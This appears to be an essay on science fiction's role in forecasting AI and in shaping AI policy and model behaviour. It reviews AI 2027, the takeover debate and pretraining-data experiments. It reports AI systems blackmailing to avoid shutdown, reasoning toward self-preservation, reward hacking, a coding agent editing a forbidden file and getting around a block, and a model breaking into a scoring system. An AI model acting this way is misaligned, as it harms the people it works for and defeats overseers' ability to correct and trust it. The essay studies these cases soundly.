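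Finn has an obvious interest in the method, and his evidence is mostly that participants were satisfied. Walton and his fellow editor Polina Levontin are more sceptical in *Vector*'s *Futures* (2023), an issue of the British Science Fiction Association's magazine. They find the idea that novelists can rigorously extrapolate the future as implausible as an elf on a unicorn. In their view, writers more often illustrate a future that somebody else has chosen, and armed forces have hired writers to make experts' scenarios more moving. A story used this way adds emotion to a forecast without adding information, so it may worsen the planners' biases. Stephen Oram, a novelist who edited the issue with them, recommends looking at a wide range of stories and never using a single one as a prediction.

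Slocombe (2023), in *Science Fiction and the Predictable Perils of Superforecasting*, an article in the same issue, compares fictional forecasters with real ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used the name "superforecasters" for volunteers who did exceptionally well in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. They gave probabilities for questions with a clear deadline, usually months away at most, so their forecasts could be scored. The Brier score, a common method, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A novel can't be scored this way, because its author gives no probabilities and often no date.

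Slocombe uses novels to explain what people wrongly expect from forecasting, not to compare how often novelists and superforecasters are right. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, the mathematician Hari Seldon predicts the fall of a galactic empire, but his method works only if the population doesn't know about the prediction. Real forecasters seldom have that advantage. Slocombe imagines military forecasters who see an 80 per cent chance of a successful drone attack on a base. Their commanders move the valuable equipment, the enemy notices and attacks somewhere else, and nobody can tell whether the original forecast was any good.

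He also borrows the idea of an "outside context problem" from the novelist Iain M. Banks. In Banks's example, the people of a prosperous island have good reason to expect their prosperity to continue, until a steamship arrives and its crew announce that the island now belongs to an empire. Forecasters who work from past trends can't see such an event coming. This is a serious problem for forecasting AI takeover, which has never happened and so has no past rate to start from. Superforecasters' methods are weakest here, which is the best reason to consult stories as well. But the islanders could have told many stories about strangers arriving by sea and still not known which to prepare for.

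### *AI 2027*, a story its authors can grade

Some researchers have tried to write stories that are also forecasts. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes the next few years at a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over more and more of its research until they become far more capable than people during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which AI systems kill almost everyone and another in which people keep control.

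In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepted that a vague statement is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but he thought it valuable to work out a specific possibility in detail even if it was unlikely. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed. They didn't claim that the whole sequence was probable, so the seven-step calculation is not an objection to their project, though it is a good warning to readers.

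Unlike most science fiction, *AI 2027* gives dates and figures for things that people already measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first part of the story with what had happened. They recommend writing a detailed forecast, waiting, measuring how fast events are moving compared with the story, and then adjusting the rest of the forecast to match.

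| Prediction for 2025 | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 per cent of the story's pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, including one that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, but that few people would use them.

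The 65 per cent depends on several choices. It is an average across categories of prediction, which Lifland and Kokotajlo used because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power and they didn't want those to dominate the result. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Another choice was which forecast to use for the length of programming task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. This length was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

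The hardest quantity to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, had overestimated this speedup for the start of 2025, so later reaching the level it had first assumed counted as little progress. The group told a reader that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. One of the graders said in an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the story.

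Other predictions were too easy or too vague to be informative. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written set of principles was already accurate when they published it. A reader objected that they had never specified how often a company must update a model for the updates to count as "frequent". They also graded their own predictions, although they published the individual results and chose the less flattering average.

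The authors changed their forecasts. They calculated that if progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's pace, AI would go from fully automating programming in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, those dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February, Lifland's own median date for fully automated programming was in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project updated its timelines again in April and August.

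These grades are much better evidence about the speed of AI progress than about either ending. An accurate revenue forecast gives little reason to trust how the story ends, because a company can earn $20 billion a year whether its AI will later obey it or kill everyone. The steps that lead to a takeover come later in the story, and the most important one, the AI secretly developing its own goals, would be hard to confirm even after it happened.

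### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky has since used fiction himself to argue about AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would have goals nobody intended, and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

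In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers parables instead of evidence. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to help automate jobs, and they open by acknowledging that their critics think this work will destroy the world. In the book's main chapter on misalignment, they count an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They say this makes it hard even to identify the premises they are supposed to answer.

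Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation of present AI could count against it. If a model behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a sign of alien goals, and if it behaves well, they say that its training would have taught it to seem friendly anyway. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence. They add that the bad behaviour cited in the book, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, is typical of humans and so doesn't suggest an alien mind.

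The comparison with the colleague is only partly fair, because people understand why colleagues bring biscuits far better than they understand why a language model is polite. When the essay reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that some dangers might not show up until AI is much more capable. If a person can already work out how a model could fake good behaviour during training, a more capable model might work it out too, so the lack of an example today is weak reassurance. On this view, Sable illustrates an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make separately, and critics should answer that argument.

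One way to check whether a story is only an illustration is to remove it and see whether an argument remains. Here one does, because Barnett and colleagues restate the argument in a few sentences and dispute it without using Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced a human taste for ice cream that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so the results of training should be easier to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that people will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe, but Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate systems that are powerful enough to reveal problems and too weak to defeat everyone.

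Those disagreements are about training and the speed of progress, and no story can settle them. The commenter is right that a logical argument can be good evidence without an experiment, but its premises still have to be true. Researchers have to investigate whether training gives AI systems lasting unintended goals.

Both sides use imaginary cases. Yudkowsky and Soares say it wouldn't matter whether captive dragons grew up slowly or quickly, because the adults would eventually kill their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. Yudkowsky made a very similar point about fictional evidence in 2007. But Barnett and colleagues support their own case with another imaginary example, generations of genetically enhanced humans.

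Yudkowsky's old essay also suggests why a story may still influence forecasters after they exclude it on paper. He warned that a film can affect people's estimates even if they don't believe it, because it comes to mind so easily. Many readers of his book will remember what Sable did long after they have forgotten the premises meant to make it likely.

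## Do stories shape the debates and the AI systems they are said to predict?

If a newspaper falsely reports that a bank is about to fail, and customers withdraw their money until it does, the newspaper caused the failure rather than foresaw it. A story about AI could come true in a similar way, by frightening voters, prompting a law, inspiring an engineer or becoming part of the text from which an AI learns how to behave. Its resemblance to later events would then be poor evidence that its writer understood AI.

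### What people take from films

Yudkowsky suspected that films influence even people who don't believe them. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked for this kind of influence by interviewing 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was taking a scientific or technical degree. They held half of the interviews in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the rest in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and then a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected.

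Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting, though only 15 said they liked it. Eight said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

The students easily described bad futures, such as uprisings and machine dictatorships, and some just named a film. Their descriptions of good futures were mostly brief or close to the present, such as robots that did the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "AI futures imagination gap". But few students expected the films to come true. Most thought science fiction exaggerated real problems, while six called it entirely unrealistic and two highly realistic. Students in the second round relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and lost jobs, because many had used AI by then.

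The interviews can't show that films caused the gap. People may find disaster easier to describe than happiness on any subject, and Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask about another technology for comparison. They worry that people who can't picture a good future in detail will struggle to debate which future they want. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. They also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. Some writers encourage this. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" links critics of technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, as Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) point out in *The Stories We Govern By*.

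An experiment is a better way to find causes. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter described one on the website Good Authority. They surveyed about 1,000 people about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and asked some of them about science fiction films first. People who had seen many such films were more opposed to the weapons, according to a passage quoted by the entertainment news site Bleeding Cool. Answering the film questions first strengthened opposition among the most knowledgeable fans, but not in the sample as a whole.

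The first result is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who already distrust military technology enjoy films that express that distrust. The second comes from an experiment, but the effect appeared in only one subgroup, which makes it more likely to be a fluke than an effect seen in all participants.

Carpenter found that campaigners gain no extra support by calling fully autonomous weapons "killer robots", a name that sounds like an attempt to draw on fear from films. People supported the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" about as much as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she adds that most of the references to science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign groups.

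Watching science fiction can also be associated with enthusiasm for a technology. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, which *Caprica* portrays grimly. This is another correlation, and the influence may run in either direction.

The clearest evidence that stories change political attitudes comes from outside research on AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The fiction had no detectable effect on their trust in politics, although people usually expect one. A film about AI might therefore change what its audience thinks is justified without changing what they expect to happen.

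### *WarGames* and the European Parliament

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for computer games accidentally dials into the military computer that controls America's missiles. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and the computer tries to play it with real missiles. President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to his advisers a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought.

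In September 1984, fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, on the security of telecommunications and computers. The directive doesn't mention *WarGames*. The reason it gives is that foreign nations, terrorists and criminals could easily intercept and enter electronic systems. It also replaced a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, so the government had started on part of the problem before the film existed. The evidence for the film's influence is the order of events and what officials later told Kaplan. This shows that Reagan asked the question because of the film, but not that the directive would not have been written without it.

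Congress acknowledged the film more openly. At a House hearing in September 1983, the chairman showed a clip from it before taking testimony from a teenager who had broken into real computers that summer. A House report on the 1984 computer-crime law called the film's portrayal of dialling into computers realistic.

The film was realistic partly because its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that computers with many users were insecure. *WarGames* repeated an old technical warning rather than anticipating the problem, but it brought that warning to the president, who could act on it. In the sixteen years since Ware's paper, the warning had not reached anyone who could.

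Reagan's directive was about keeping intruders out of computers, which is only half of the plot of *WarGames*. The film is also about a learning machine that has replaced the officers who launch missiles, much as Wiener had feared in 1960. The directive did not cover whether a computer should control the weapons.

The first recital of the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, "who coined the word". Čapek himself credited his brother Josef with the word. Another recital says that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

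The proposal for "electronic persons" comes much later, in paragraph 59, and has little to do with these stories. The Parliament asked the European Commission to consider six possible ways to deal with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was a legal status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots responsible for the damage they cause. The proposal is about who pays for that damage, and the resolution doesn't argue that robots might suffer or deserve freedom. The American legislators who want to ban AI personhood are also concerned with who pays.

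More than 150 experts objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter, blaming it partly on a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction". The stories in the opening recital made that accusation easy, but lawyers had been discussing legal personhood for AI since Solum's 1992 article, and companies were already legal persons. Fiction seems to have shaped the resolution's introduction more than the idea of personhood itself. In October 2020 the Parliament took the opposite position, stating in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

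### Builders who cite fiction

In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation, Sam Altman posted the single word "her", a reference to Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which Scarlett Johansson voices the AI. He had called the film "incredibly prophetic" the year before. Johansson then disclosed that she had refused his request to voice the product, and complained that one of its voices sounded very like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said it belonged to another actress and was not an imitation.

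*Her* therefore can't be given full credit for predicting the product. Jonze had also drawn on existing technology, since he got the idea after trying an early chatbot about a decade before. But it would be wrong to say the film caused talking chatbots, because Apple had put a talking assistant on its phones in 2011 and companies had plenty of commercial reasons to improve on it. The film is more likely to have influenced the choice of voice and the way Altman presented it.

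The same caution applies to most of the examples. Elon Musk's company xAI named its chatbot Grok after a word in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961) and said it had modelled the chatbot on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, but Grok is a language model much like its competitors. Joseph Engelberger, who founded the first company to sell industrial robots, is a stronger case. He credited his interest in robots to Asimov's stories, in which Asimov had wanted to present robots as useful machines with safeguards.

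Other builders have taken up ideas that writers meant as warnings. In a much-repeated 2021 joke by the comedy writer Alex Blechman, a company announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. M. Thomas Gammarino, in a World Literature Today essay on whether science fiction tried to warn us about AI, argues that a warning can also advertise the technology. A writer has to show how powerful a machine is to make it frightening, and an investor or a general may remember the power and assume that somebody will solve the problem of control.

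This can happen with warnings outside fiction too. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, despite his warnings, had done more than anyone else to speed up advanced AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman has a motive to tease a critic, so his ranking isn't worth much, but he was in a position to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI.

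### How an AI could learn the part

Stories may influence AI systems more directly. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing that includes novels, film summaries, jokes about Skynet and research papers about machines that deceive their makers. If the model then has to continue a passage in which an AI learns that someone plans to disconnect it, the most likely next event may be that the AI fights back.

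Developers next train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. This second stage, post-training, rewards good answers and discourages bad ones, but it can't include every situation. In a situation unlike those in post-training, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. For this to happen, the model only has to treat itself as the AI in the passage, without believing the stories or wanting anything.

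Hu, Wright and colleagues tested part of this idea at Anthropic in 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is marked instead of doing the task. They trained copies of Claude on invented documents, some claiming that Claude often does this and others that it never does. None of the documents showed how to do it. The copies trained on documents claiming that Claude often cheats cheated more. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and ordinary post-training removed most of the effect.

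### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled version of the experiment that started from the beginning of training. They built several small language models that differed only in what their training text said about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages about villains such as HAL. They trained others on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AIs behaved badly or well. The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text and took the form of research papers, news reports, science fiction passages and film summaries.

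Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. In one question, based on an episode in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. For about a third of the questions, no added document described a similar situation. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers. Guessing at random would give 50%.

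| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | Before post-training, unfamiliar questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The good examples had the largest effect. They cut misaligned answers from 45 per cent to 9, also reduced them on unfamiliar questions, and still had an effect after every model had gone through the same post-training. The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret. Spread throughout training, they raised the rate only from 45 to 51 per cent, close to what guessing would produce, and had no effect on unfamiliar questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one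 trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on a lot of bad behaviour may make it easier to train out later. But when they added about a tenth as many bad examples at the end of training instead, the rate rose to 74 per cent and stayed above the ordinary model's after post-training.

These results show that text about AI in a model's training data can change the model's choices. They don't show that science fiction is responsible, because the filter removed news and research as well as novels, and the invented documents mixed fiction with other kinds of text. Tice and colleagues also tried giving good examples only through stories, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than the short, direct documents. The possible reasons they give are that the stories had little to do with the dangers in the questions,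 that much of the text was scenery and plot, and that the models may have been too small to apply a lesson from such a story to a question about designing a successor.

The models were also far less capable than current ones. They answered multiple-choice questions and could not take actions. Training was too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance.

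### What Anthropic said about the blackmail

Anthropic has tried to find out why Claude resorted to blackmail in the 2025 shutdown tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour while training the model to be helpful and harmless. The behaviour might have spread from training in other skills, such as programming. Or the safety training might have had a gap, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but the tests required it to use tools and act alone.

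They suggest that Claude took the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would, having "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed a broader source, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

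In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name should have made little difference if the sabotage had come only from reasoning that it would achieve the model's goal. The result supports the view that post-training attached good behaviour to a character called Claude and left the model's idea of other AIs unchanged.

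Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change that idea with better stories. They generated fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories were about blackmail. Many described the AI's thoughts as it stayed calm in a difficult conversation or dealt with its own mistakes. Training on these stories together with documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding the stories reduced bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone.

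This conflicts with the poor results Tice and colleagues got from stories. The most likely reasons are that Claude is a much more capable model and that Anthropic's stories explained why the AI behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

However, the success of stories about well-behaved AI is weak evidence that stories about badly behaved AI caused the behaviour. Anthropic got an even larger improvement from a small set of chats that contain no stories about AI. In these chats, a person asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the AI answers thoughtfully. Anthropic has not reported training a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it still resorts to blackmail.

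### Rewards, reasoning and role-play

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before the 2026 experiments, gives the main rival explanation. Responding to the complaint that scenarios like *AI 2027* might teach AIs to misbehave, the group argued that post-training matters far more than stories. It pointed out that Claude doesn't act like the Terminator and shares its makers' interest in animal welfare, which is rare among fictional robots. The group worries more about training that rewards models for solving hard problems, because it may teach them to treat rules as obstacles. In the group's example, a programming agent at Replit edited a file it had been told to leave alone, wrote a separate program to get around a block, and then tried to persuade the users to make the change for it.

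One reader objected that an AI might still fall back on the characters it learned in pretraining when it meets something its later training didn't prepare it for. Kutasov and colleagues later reached much the same view, and their results are evidence against the claim that pretraining hardly matters. Tice and colleagues also found evidence against it, because a gap between 35 and 13 per cent remained after they gave their models identical post-training.

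Neither experiment tests the group's central claim, though. Tice and colleagues didn't include the kind of training that rewards success on hard problems. Kutasov and colleagues argue that rewards weren't the source of the blackmail, since the models' behaviour kept improving during reward training. But that training used only exercises meant to make the models harmless. They also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

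The two explanations may fit different kinds of misbehaviour. Blackmailing an engineer over an affair is what a character in a thriller would do. Breaking into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, looks much more like the result of training for high scores, and few stories could have suggested it. The AI researcher Owain Evans makes a similar distinction in an interview summarised by Qureshi. He guesses that most of what sophisticated models do comes from the characters they play, but that reward hacking may come from a motive that isn't fully part of the character.

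A third possibility is that the models reason their way to bad behaviour, as Omohundro expected. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. It reasoned that it had to act because being decommissioned would end its ability to serve them, which is almost exactly Omohundro's argument. But after training on the advice chats, the model considered the same blackmail and rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethics. Recognising that shutdown would interfere with its goal therefore did not by itself determine what the model did. The explanations also overlap, since a model could have learned this argument from stories or from Omohundro.

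Evidence suggests that the danger is real even if models are role-playing, though some people take the role-play explanation to mean otherwise. The Jerusalem Post reports that models behaved more dangerously when they treated a situation as real rather than as a test. Imitating AIs in stories can also lead a model to send a real threatening email.

To separate the explanations properly, researchers would need to remove only the fiction from a capable model's training data, keep the news and research, and then give it and an ordinary model the same rewards for solving hard problems. If both models misbehaved equally, the stories would have contributed little to the misbehavior. If only the ordinary model misbehaved, fiction would explain much of the resemblance between HAL and a blackmailing chatbot.

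### Should writers stop writing about hostile AI?

The AI Futures Project thinks that one more story makes almost no difference, and rough arithmetic supports this. A 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The main training text in the experiment by Tice and colleagues had 500 billion tokens, equivalent to nearly four million such novels. The bad examples they added to it were equivalent to about 37,500 novels. A famous film such as *The Terminator* has more influence than its script alone would suggest, because people summarise it, argue about it and joke about it, and a model can learn about the film from what they write.

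The group also argues that if stories turn out to matter, AI companies can filter them out of the training text, which would be far easier than persuading everyone to stop writing them. But Tice and colleagues found that removing most discussion of AI helped much less than keeping it all and adding good examples. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers doing something harmful, sees what it would gain and decides against it.
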